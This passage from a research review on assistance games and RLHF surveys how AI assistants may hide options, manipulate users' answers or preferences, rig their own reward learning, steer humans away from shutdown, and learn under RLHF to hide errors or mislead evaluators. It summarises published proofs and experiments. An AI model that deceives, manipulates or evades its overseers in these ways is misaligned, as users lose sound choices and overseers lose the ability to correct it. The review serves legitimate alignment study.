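Most people would expect the assistant to ask her what she wants. According to the paper, an assistant with many decisions to make would have to ask so many questions that it would be a nuisance. But the game ends after two choices, so it does not include the harm done if she discovers the false label. If she learned that some displays were tests, she might choose differently on every display, and her choices would then be worse evidence of what she wants.

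### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information, but only if the human is fallible. A user has to run a command with one of two options, called flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact value of each flag, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4.

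She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she is more likely to choose the wrong flag when the difference between them is small.

| What she reads | Value she expects from the better flag | Chance she picks it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The two cases for the manual are equally likely, so the comparison is

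summary: 4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

manual: ½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86.

The manual slightly improves her choice when the stakes are high but makes it much worse when they are low, so withholding the size of the difference helps her on average. Emmons and colleagues proved that for every β above zero there is a game in which the best assistant must interfere, in both senses, for this reason.

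In this example, the summary is better than the manual only if β is above about 0.77. More generally, the paper proves that extra information does not harm someone who chooses almost at random. It also proves that information lowers a very accurate chooser's expected payoff if it reveals only how much better the best option is, and never which option is best. (The printed proposition reverses this last inequality, but its proof and the surrounding text support the direction given here.) *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) has a related result about a sender who wants to persuade a receiver prone to the same kind of error. In one class of problems, the sender's best strategy reveals more to a less rational receiver.

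The example is weaker evidence about people than it looks. The paper motivates the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but length isn't part of the calculation. Both documents state which flag is better, and in the model the user picks the other one 27 percent of the time because little is at stake. The gain from the summary is also small, at most about 0.09 for any β.

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which reading does take effort. A well-intentioned adviser chooses what information to give a person, and cares only about the quality of the person's decision, not the effort it takes. If the decision involves a single issue, giving full information is always best. If it involves several, withholding some information can lead to a better decision, because the person may pay more attention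 to the rest.

### The product-choice experiment

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has a benefit and a cost. The human chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human can see only the first attribute, while the assistant can see the second attribute of some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the human chooses from the rest by the first attribute alone. Under these rules, the assistant does best to hide the products whose second attribute it expects to be lowest, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

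They ran 30,000 trials for each setting and varied the human's β, the number of products the assistant could see, and the number it hid. The table gives exact averages calculated from the rules of the game, and the simulations show the same pattern.

| Human | Products the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random (β = 0) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
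| Never errs | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Never errs | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Never errs | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

An assistant serving someone who picks at random should hide four products, which amounts to making the choice itself, even though it can see only two of the ten attributes and she can see five. If the human never errs and the assistant knows nothing she doesn't, hiding any product only makes her worse off. If the assistant has private information, hiding some products conveys that information to her, but it also removes products she might have had good reason to choose. The assistant should hide more products as it sees more attributes, up to a point.

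Hiding products is a crude way to communicate. If the assistant could see all five products and tell her each one's second attribute, she would always pick the best product and earn about 1.48. Hiding two or three products achieves just over half of that improvement over hiding none. The human in the experiment also draws no conclusions from which products are missing, and the assistant has to hide the same number whatever it sees. The experiment therefore measures how useful filtering is in one small game where nothing better is possible.

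### An overseer who cannot know the policy

All these results concern an assistant that shares the human's payoff and acts optimally. They prove that hiding information can be part of good assistance, so an assistant that hides something does not necessarily have bad goals. The results don't establish why real assistants would hide things, and Emmons and colleagues expect a mixture of good and bad reasons. They also leave open whether more capable assistants will hide more. A more capable assistant usually has more private information, which increases the incentive to hide things, but it may also be better at explaining what it knows, which reduces that incentive.

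The reassuring theorem about policies is the hardest to apply when the assistant is far more capable than its overseer. Under the theorem, the overseer loses nothing she could have used, provided she knows the assistant's policy and can work out what follows from it. But she cannot predict what an assistant would filter out if it relies on knowledge and reasoning she lacks. Accurate probabilities over the possible policies would be enough in principle, but she would need some way to get them.

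Evidence is mixed on how well people deal with missing information. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch readings from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. One group had a voice assistant that shortened its alerts when it expected the listener to fill in the rest from an earlier briefing. It might say "battery low", for example, without the number of the drone. Going by the message alone, participants would have interpreted these alerts correctly 29 percent of the time, but 93 percent of their first clicks after them were correct. By the end of a round they had resolved 95.3 percent of the shortened alerts, compared with 97.9 percent of the complete ones. People can evidently understand a helpful assistant that leaves things out. But the briefing had given them what they needed to complete the message, and the assistant always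 told the truth. The overseer of a much more capable assistant has had no such briefing and cannot assume that the assistant is helpful.

People do worse when the other side can gain from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders could choose whether to reveal what they knew. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they had not been told unless they received repeated feedback. An overseer gets such feedback when she installs a version that fails, but not about a hidden option she never tried.

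The amount of information an assistant provides is also a poor guide to its goals. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* models a sender and a receiver for whom attention takes effort. If their interests agree, the sender withholds detail when the right action is clear-cut and the stakes are high, and just recommends that action. If their interests conflict, the sender may do best by providing so much detail that the receiver gets distracted and makes mistakes.

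Even with an open channel to the user, an assistant may not disclose what it knows. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that noted a relevant constraint in its private reasoning but left it out of its reply. The user then confirmed a cancellation without knowing about the constraint. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five language models adapted their answers to what they remembered about a user, and silently left out facts critical to a decision at rates from 7 to 49 percent. Choosing the points an answer had to include first, and only then applying the user's profile, restored much of the missing content. These cases do not fit the theorems, because nobody has shown that the models share the user's payoff or act optimally.

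Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would work fairly well for the CUDA list. The user could look at the full list, install one of the hidden versions on a spare machine and see whether it fails. After enough tests, she would have good evidence about how the assistant filters. These controls help much less when she cannot test the assistant's judgement. Suppose it reduces a thousand designs for a power grid to three. She can ask to see the other 997, but she cannot tell whether it was right to reject them.

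How much this matters depends on what a bad filter could do. These figures extend the CUDA example and are not a published result. A good filter raises the user's average payoff from 0.53 to 1. If a bad filter led her to a version that doesn't work, worth 0, she should accept filtering unless the chance of a bad filter exceeded 47 percent. If it led her to a version that did damage worth −100, that threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent. Requiring the assistant to wait for permission would not remove this risk, because it may still have chosen everything its overseer sees when she decides whether to switch it off.

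## An assistant that steers what the human says or wants

Besides choosing what Harriet sees, an assistant can affect what she tells it. Leading questions, flattery or steady pressure may change her answers, and over months they may change what she wants. If some answers are easier to satisfy than others, the assistant may prefer an easy answer to a true one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives gradually enter the user's preferences while it appears to serve the user. But the assistant in an assistance game has no objectives of its own, so it would need some other reason to steer her.

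### Why the standard model gives no reason to steer

Suppose that Harriet wants either a beach holiday or a walking holiday, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. The beach is worth 10 to her if she wants it. Walking is worth only 1 if she wants that, because the season is wet, and the holiday she doesn't want is worth 0. If the assistant asks a neutral question, she answers truthfully and it books the right holiday, which gives an average of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. If it talks her into saying "beach" every time, it learns nothing and books the beach every time, for an average of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Her answer has become easier to satisfy, but the payoff still depends on θ, which the conversation did not change. (This example is an illustration and not a published result.)

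The general reason lies in Bayes' rule. Let b(θ) be the assistant's probability for θ now and b′(θ) its probability after the next answer. Whatever the assistant does,

E[b′(θ)] = b(θ).

An assistant that reasons correctly can choose how much to learn about θ, but it cannot expect its belief to move in a direction it chooses. It may still mislead Harriet, as with the false label on the computing cluster, but it does so to learn more about the true value of θ.

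This argument has two limits. First, the assistant loses no information from a distortion it can reverse. If it knows that Harriet always says the opposite of what she means, it learns as much as it would from an honest answer. So if it has even a slight reason to distort her answers in this way, nothing in the game discourages it from doing so. Second, the argument covers only answers that do nothing except inform. If her answer operates an off switch, an assistant that expects her to make a mistake may steer her away from the switch for the same reason that it might refuse to defer to her.

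The assistant ends up serving an easy answer instead of a true one only if something else goes wrong. It may have a wrong model of the human and misread the answers it has distorted. Its learning process may treat an influenced answer as valid. Or Harriet's preferences may change, which can make the easy answer the true one.

### Distorted answers that the assistant thinks it can decode

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example of the first problem. An operator is equally likely to want outcome 0, 1 or 2, and reports which one. The assistant can manipulate the operator before the report. There are two possible operators, and manipulation raises one operator's report by one and lowers the other's by one, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2.

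| Operator wants | Report if left alone | Report of operator A if manipulated | Report of operator B if manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

(The printed description makes operator B truthful even under manipulation, but the policy it gives for that case fits the shift shown here. The averages below are the same either way.)

An assistant that believes it is dealing with operator A can manipulate the operator, subtract one from the report and get the right answer. If it is actually dealing with operator B, it does 1 when the operator wants 0, 2 when the operator wants 1, and 0 when the operator wants 2. The paper gives the average payoff as −2/3, which is worse than the 0 from shutting down. An assistant that does not manipulate the operator and follows the report averages 2/3 with either operator. These averages would result, for example,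 if 0 means shutdown and is worth 0, a task the operator wants is worth 1, and a task the operator does not want is worth −1.

The assistant manipulates because, in this game, manipulating and then decoding correctly earns slightly more than being honest. Carey and Everitt conclude that it will manipulate in whichever way suits the operator it thinks more likely, and will do badly if it guesses wrong. The mistake would not show in the reports, since both operators produce each number a third of the time.

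How sure the assistant has to be depends on what manipulation gains. Suppose it adds a bonus of *b* to the payoffs above, and let *q* be the assistant's probability that it has the right operator in mind. Manipulating is better than honesty if

(2/3)q − (2/3)(1 − q) + b > 2/3, or q > 1 − 3b/4.

With a bonus of 0.01, *q* has to exceed 99.25 percent. (This calculation extends the example and is not a published result.) So an assistant with serious doubts about how people respond to pressure would leave the operator alone, at least when it has little to gain. The danger comes from an assistant that is confident in a detailed but mistaken theory of how people respond to manipulation.

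### A goal that depends on the assistant's first move

Armstrong, in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, argues that an assistant might in practice choose the human's goal even though, on paper, it is only learning about it. In his example, nothing the players do in the first step earns a reward or affects the next state of the world. But one of the assistant's possible first actions is manipulative: a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the assistant takes it, the human then behaves like someone with goal θ₂. Otherwise the human behaves like someone with goal θ₁. With I equal to 1 if the assistant manipulates and 0 if it does not, the human's policy is

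π = (1 − I) · π(θ₁) + I · π(θ₂).

The assistant knows that the policy has this form and must infer what the human wants. It could conclude that the human wants θ₁ and that manipulation merely causes irrational behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot establish this. Designers would have to tell the assistant which of its actions are manipulative, and if they could list all of those actions, little of the problem would remain.

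The other possibility is that the human has one unchanging goal with a condition in it: serve θ₁ unless you manipulate me, in which case serve θ₂. Written as a reward, it is

R* = (1 − I) · R(θ₁) + I · R(θ₂).

The original definition of CIRL excludes goals like R*, because it makes rewards depend only on the current state and actions, not on what the assistant did at the start. If designers allow rewards to depend on the whole history, R* becomes a legitimate goal. The assistant then learns a fixed fact about the human, as in the standard model, and Armstrong calls it "technically immune" to bias. But it still decides which goal it will have to satisfy. If it could get a reward of 5 by serving θ₁ and 10 by serving θ₂, it manipulates the human so that it has to serve θ₂.

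Even this depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying R(θ₂) by 0.1 doesn't change how a manipulated human behaves, but it reduces the 10 to 1, and the assistant then leaves the human alone. No observation can distinguish the two versions, so the assistant's choice depends on its prior. Designers might try to set the scales so that the assistant never gains from manipulation, but the assistant would then have to recognise which goals contain such a condition. That depends on how the goals are written, since even a simple goal can be written as a mixture of two others. A preference for simple explanations may make matters worse, because someone whom the assistant has forcibly injected with heroin may look like a seeker of opioids, which is much simpler to describe than a human being.

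A comment on the article replies that CIRL lacks only a hidden human state that the assistant's actions can affect. Both players see the state of the world, so it can't include the human's changeable state of mind. Another comment calls these failings minor, since nobody can expect a machine to work out what people want if they can't work it out themselves. But in Armstrong's example, the human may have known what they wanted until the assistant intervened.

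A hidden state would help if the designers also specified that θ₁ remains the goal however that state changes. The assistant would then have no reason to administer the drug, because satisfying the craving would earn it no reward. If the designers instead let the changed behaviour count as evidence of a different goal, the assistant would again have an incentive to administer the drug. Someone has to decide which changes in a person should change the assistant's goal, because the mathematics of CIRL doesn't determine this.

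### Learning processes that the assistant can rig

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem more generally, considering a machine that learns its reward function while acting on it. A learning process ρ assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), given the history h of everything that has happened. The machine tries to do well by whichever reward function it ends up with, so it has an incentive to influence which one that is.

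They define two ways in which a process can resist interference:

- A process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about that fact. With μ for the environment and η for the rule linking environments to rewards, the condition is P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h). If no such rule exists, the process is influenceable.
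- A process is unriggable if the average reward function the machine expects to end up with, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable.

In their example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent. The child moves around a small grid and adopts the goal recommended by the first parent it asks, either banker or doctor. If it asks nobody, it gives each goal half the weight. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a would-be banker, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a would-be doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is nearer than the mother, but the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct when judging the results.

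| What the child knows in advance | Learning process | What it does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Best achievable by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
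| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the child already knows what its mother will say, but it walks over to her anyway because banking becomes its goal only when it hears her say so. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In the second row, the child avoids asking a question because it knows the answer and doesn't want it. Half of the banker's 10, minus one step, is worth more to the child than anything a doctor could earn.

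The third row shows why being unriggable isn't enough. Whichever parent the child asks, the two careers are equally likely, so its choice of parent cannot change the average. But when the parents disagree, nothing fixed before it asks determines its career, and it follows the parent who is nearer. In an example from chess, a coin toss decides whether a machine will play white or black, and the machine is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it earns points when the other side wins. White and black remain equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the swap leaves the average reward function unchanged. The machine makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

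Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is true only in a weaker sense. Given a large enough set of possible environments, one can construct, for each unriggable process, an uninfluenceable process with the same average results. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that a machine with an unriggable process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, its reward functions can always be relabelled so that the machine would pick such a policy.

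The standard assistance game passes the stricter test because θ is a fact that nothing in the game can alter. This agrees with the result about Harriet's holiday. But Armstrong's conditional goal R* also passes, because it is fixed before play begins. Ruling out influence over the learning process therefore protects people only if designers have tied that process to the right fact.

### Preferences that really change

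All this assumes that the human has a fixed goal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that people's preferences change with age, mood, circumstances and the act of choosing. People often come to like an option more after picking it, especially if they had no strong preference before. The way someone asks a question can also change the answer, so even an assistant that only asks questions influences the human somewhat.

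Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, with Russell among them, modify the usual decision problem to allow for this. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has the ingredients

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S contains the states of the world, A the machine's actions, and Θ the person's possible states of mind. The important difference is that T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change how the person will judge later actions. If no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person might reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

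In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first and values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment over H steps, leaving him alone scores 0 and converting him scores −100 + 100(H − 1). Converting him therefore scores higher whenever H is at least 3. The system has not misread Bob, because he is sincerely satisfied once converted.

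Serving a person's initial preferences instead can also go wrong, as a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate, valued at −10 per step, and then keeps him there. Under the same rule, if Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the machine should keep him one and convert him again if he ever recovers.

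Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | How it judges what happens | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences held at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step, since his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
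| Natural shifts | Each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Cannot help people improve on that natural course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural course unchanged | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by current preferences | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
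| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Accepts a policy only if no possible θ ranks it below inaction, then excludes any that another acceptable policy improves on for some θ and worsens for none | Often leaves only inaction |

Making a system plan less far ahead reduces some kinds of influence but not others. A system that looks only two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a system avoids it only if it plans far enough ahead to account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for this reason.

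It is hard to choose between the objectives because the right choice may depend on something the model leaves out. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with difficult music that Bob dislikes at first and comes to love, the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate. They assume throughout that the machine knows every possible θ and how each one arises, so better learning would not remove the difficulty.

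Results for assistance games avoid the difficulty by assumption, even where they allow θ to change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies many rounds in which the human may have a different preference each time. It gives efficient learning rules for both players that in the long run earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The result requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so the assistant's actions cannot change them.

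The guarantee fails if preferences can react to what the players do. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and the players score 1 point whenever the assistant identifies the preference. An opponent who knows how both players are learning, but not what they will randomly choose next, can always pick a preference that they will get right at most half the time. In hindsight, a fixed code that gave each of the two most common preferences its own signal would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. The players therefore score at least one sixth of a point per round less than that code on average, however long they play.

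In that proof a hostile opponent changes the preferences, so the proof doesn't show that an assistant would change them. The positive result still wouldn't cover an assistant with influence over θ, because the assistant's own choices would help determine the sequence. The paper's measure of success wouldn't reveal steering either. It compares the assistant's reward with the best possible for the preferences that actually occurred, so an assistant that had taught someone to want only easy things could score very well.

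### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make the learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a machine to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope in an hour's time. The machine can put its own note in the envelope. If the instruction instead specifies the reward that people would have put there had they never switched the machine on, the machine gains nothing by tampering, because its own note is no evidence of what they would have written. Armstrong and colleagues show that the same method works for any learning process. Designers pick a default policy, and the machine pursues the goal it would have learned under that policy. In the grid, if the default policy is to walk to the mother, the child pursues whatever career she would have recommended and has no reason to avoid her or to ask the father instead.

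This safeguard requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wanted assistance games to keep machines open to correction, because the safeguard works best if people never need to change their minds about how the machine learns from them. It also shares the problem with natural shifts, because a person who had never met the assistant might never have learned what a good one could have taught her.

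Another approach removes the assistant's incentive to seek a particular answer. The compensating rewards that Carey examined do this for orders to shut down. In a later version, causal indifference, the assistant prepares for orders both to shut down and to continue, but ignores its own effect on which one it gets. Carey and Everitt find that causal indifference, unlike the compensating rewards, gives the assistant a reason not to create other machines that would resist shutdown. But the assistant may still manipulate the human for some other benefit. In their example, manipulation raises the reward for the task and, as a side effect, sometimes stops the human from requesting a shutdown they want. The human loses a quarter of a point on average, even though the assistant obeys every order it receives.

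One proposal is therefore to constrain the result itself. The assistant must obey shutdown orders, ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue looks worse, and never make shutdown harmful. To check the last two directly, it would need to know what is good for the human, which is what it was supposed to learn. Even an assistant that met all three constraints could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since they would still be better off leaving it on.

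Limits on influence are more flexible than a ban. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. At each step they measure how far the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π are from those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

No Δ(t) may exceed a set maximum, and the sum of all Δ(t) may not exceed a budget B. A tutor can then change what a pupil enjoys, but only gradually and by a limited total amount.

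As the budget is defined, a lasting shift of 0.1 uses up 0.1 at every later step, so it uses 10 in total with 100 steps left but only 1 with 10 left. An assistant could therefore save its influence for the end. Because Δ compares averages, an assistant equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes might be measured as having no influence. Fixing these flaws would still leave the harder question of which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the standard for education, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also leave the size of the budget open.

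They also criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend doing nothing. That is fair for cases like Bob's, where his two possible selves want opposite things, but they overstate the point by saying that inaction always meets the standard. Inaction always passes the no-harm test because harm is measured against inaction, but ParetoUD rejects it whenever some other policy would be better for one possible self and worse for none.

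People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may welcome an assistant that teaches her to enjoy exercise but object to one that teaches her to enjoy gambling. Armstrong suggests that the human could use her first action to tell the assistant whether to manipulate her, provided she knows that manipulation is possible and can express her view of it. Carroll and colleagues consider it a limitation of their own model that it cannot directly represent such views. Kanwal and Tran use these views as constraints. One is that the person should endorse the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

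By itself, that test has the same weakness as final reward, since an assistant could change her into someone who approves. This is one reason to combine it with an influence budget. Consulting her earlier views about change prevents this but can lock those views in, and people sometimes revise their opinion of which influences they want. An assistant that respects her preferences about change still has to decide whether to follow the earlier or later ones when those preferences change.

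According to Carroll and colleagues, Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that a system designed simply to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* discusses the principle that people should shape technology and not the other way round, and gives the algorithms that select content on social media as perhaps the clearest example of why it is needed. Assuming a fixed θ avoids the incentive to change people's preferences in theory, but only by leaving out the change he warned about.

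The paper he wrote with Carroll and colleagues doesn't offer a replacement, but it suggests that designers may have to settle for acceptable rather than optimal influence, since people manage to help one another without an agreed theory of how to treat a changing self. Friends and teachers provide a useful standard, but they have limited power over the people they help, who can usually notice the influence, argue with it or leave. A much more capable assistant could change someone's preferences in ways that no friend could, and that person might be sincerely grateful for the change.

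## What trained systems have done

The assistants in the formal games follow policies derived mathematically. Developers train real assistants, commonly using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to incorporate people's preferences. The experiments most relevant to the failures this report considers used small language models, simulated users, a few dozen human evaluators and a building game, so each tests only part of the problem.

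### RLHF as a crude assistance game

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages of RLHF. First, people judge a sample of a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, then learns to imitate their judgements. Finally, training adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that learning from human comparisons can be seen as a special case of an assistance problem. The machine infers what a person wants from her only action, which is to state which of two outputs she prefers. Her choices are again usually modelled as Boltzmann-rational, here with respect to G, the total reward from a course of events. If she sees everything that happened and chooses in this way, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant,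 which is enough to find the best policy.

RLHF only roughly resembles an assistance game. In the game, the machine treats approval as evidence about θ, whereas RLHF trains a model to maximise predicted approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF gives the model no reason to stay uncertain about the user's goal. Developers usually train it to produce single replies that people rate highly, so a clarifying question, which helps only later, gets little reward.

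### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant may browse the web or run commands in the background while the person rating it sees only the reply or a log. Lang and colleagues model a rater who forms a belief about what probably happened and compares options by the return she expects under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so it learns how good events look to her rather than how good they are.

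Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the return and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Suppose the policy that RLHF favours is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best to her. The favoured policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either she overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates it less and pays for this in real return, which they call overjustification. They proved that at least one of the two must occur if what happened fully determines what she sees.

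The paper's main example again involves installing CUDA, though the numbers here are illustrative and not from the paper. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 3. A failure is worth −1 if the error message is visible and −2 if the assistant has suppressed it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability p to the assistant having hidden a failure and probability 1 − p to it having skipped the installation.

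| What the assistant does | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.5 − p |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2p |

If p is below one half, the assistant learns from her ratings to hide errors. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the switch to hiding errors came exactly where the theory predicted.

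A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the rater takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

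One remedy is to build the rater's limited view into the learning algorithm. In four test settings with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three. The theory had not guaranteed success in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attributed that result to luck. The corrected version failed in the fourth setting because of an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had arranged to suppress errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from her comparisons how much she minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues also proved that, when no such ambiguity exists, small errors in the beliefs attributed to the rater cause only small errors in the inferred return. But designers would still have to know approximately what each rater believes about things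 she did not see.

The problem also disappears if the rater knows the assistant's policy and reasons perfectly about it, which the theorem on interfering policies also required. Lang and colleagues study a setting that closely matches the concern, in which the assistant sees more than its overseer, but their evidence consists of proofs and very small games, with no human raters.

### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

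Wen and colleagues used human evaluators in a study of two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Both tasks have known right answers, but the training did not use them directly. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

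The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they approved |
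|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The reading model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, correctness rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. A method that detects deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models.

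Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a different explanation for much of this. The training program had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models were not given the story. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly and the reward model cannot check its answers, so the model can improve its score only by sounding better.

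Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one part of the setup. They did not repeat the study with people or test the other reading setup, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the training had cut off about a third of the problems. According to them, the original paper's first author defended the missing stories by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either. They reply that those judges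 had other aids, which this reward model lacked.

The human verdicts are still direct evidence that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can produce outputs that fool people who can, at least when those people are short of time. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. They also provide little evidence about machines that know more than their overseers, since the reading model misled its evaluators while knowing less about the story than they could have found out.

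### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost a company nothing and track customer satisfaction. But when the rater is the user, the model has information about that person from the conversation, while it usually has none about a paid evaluator.

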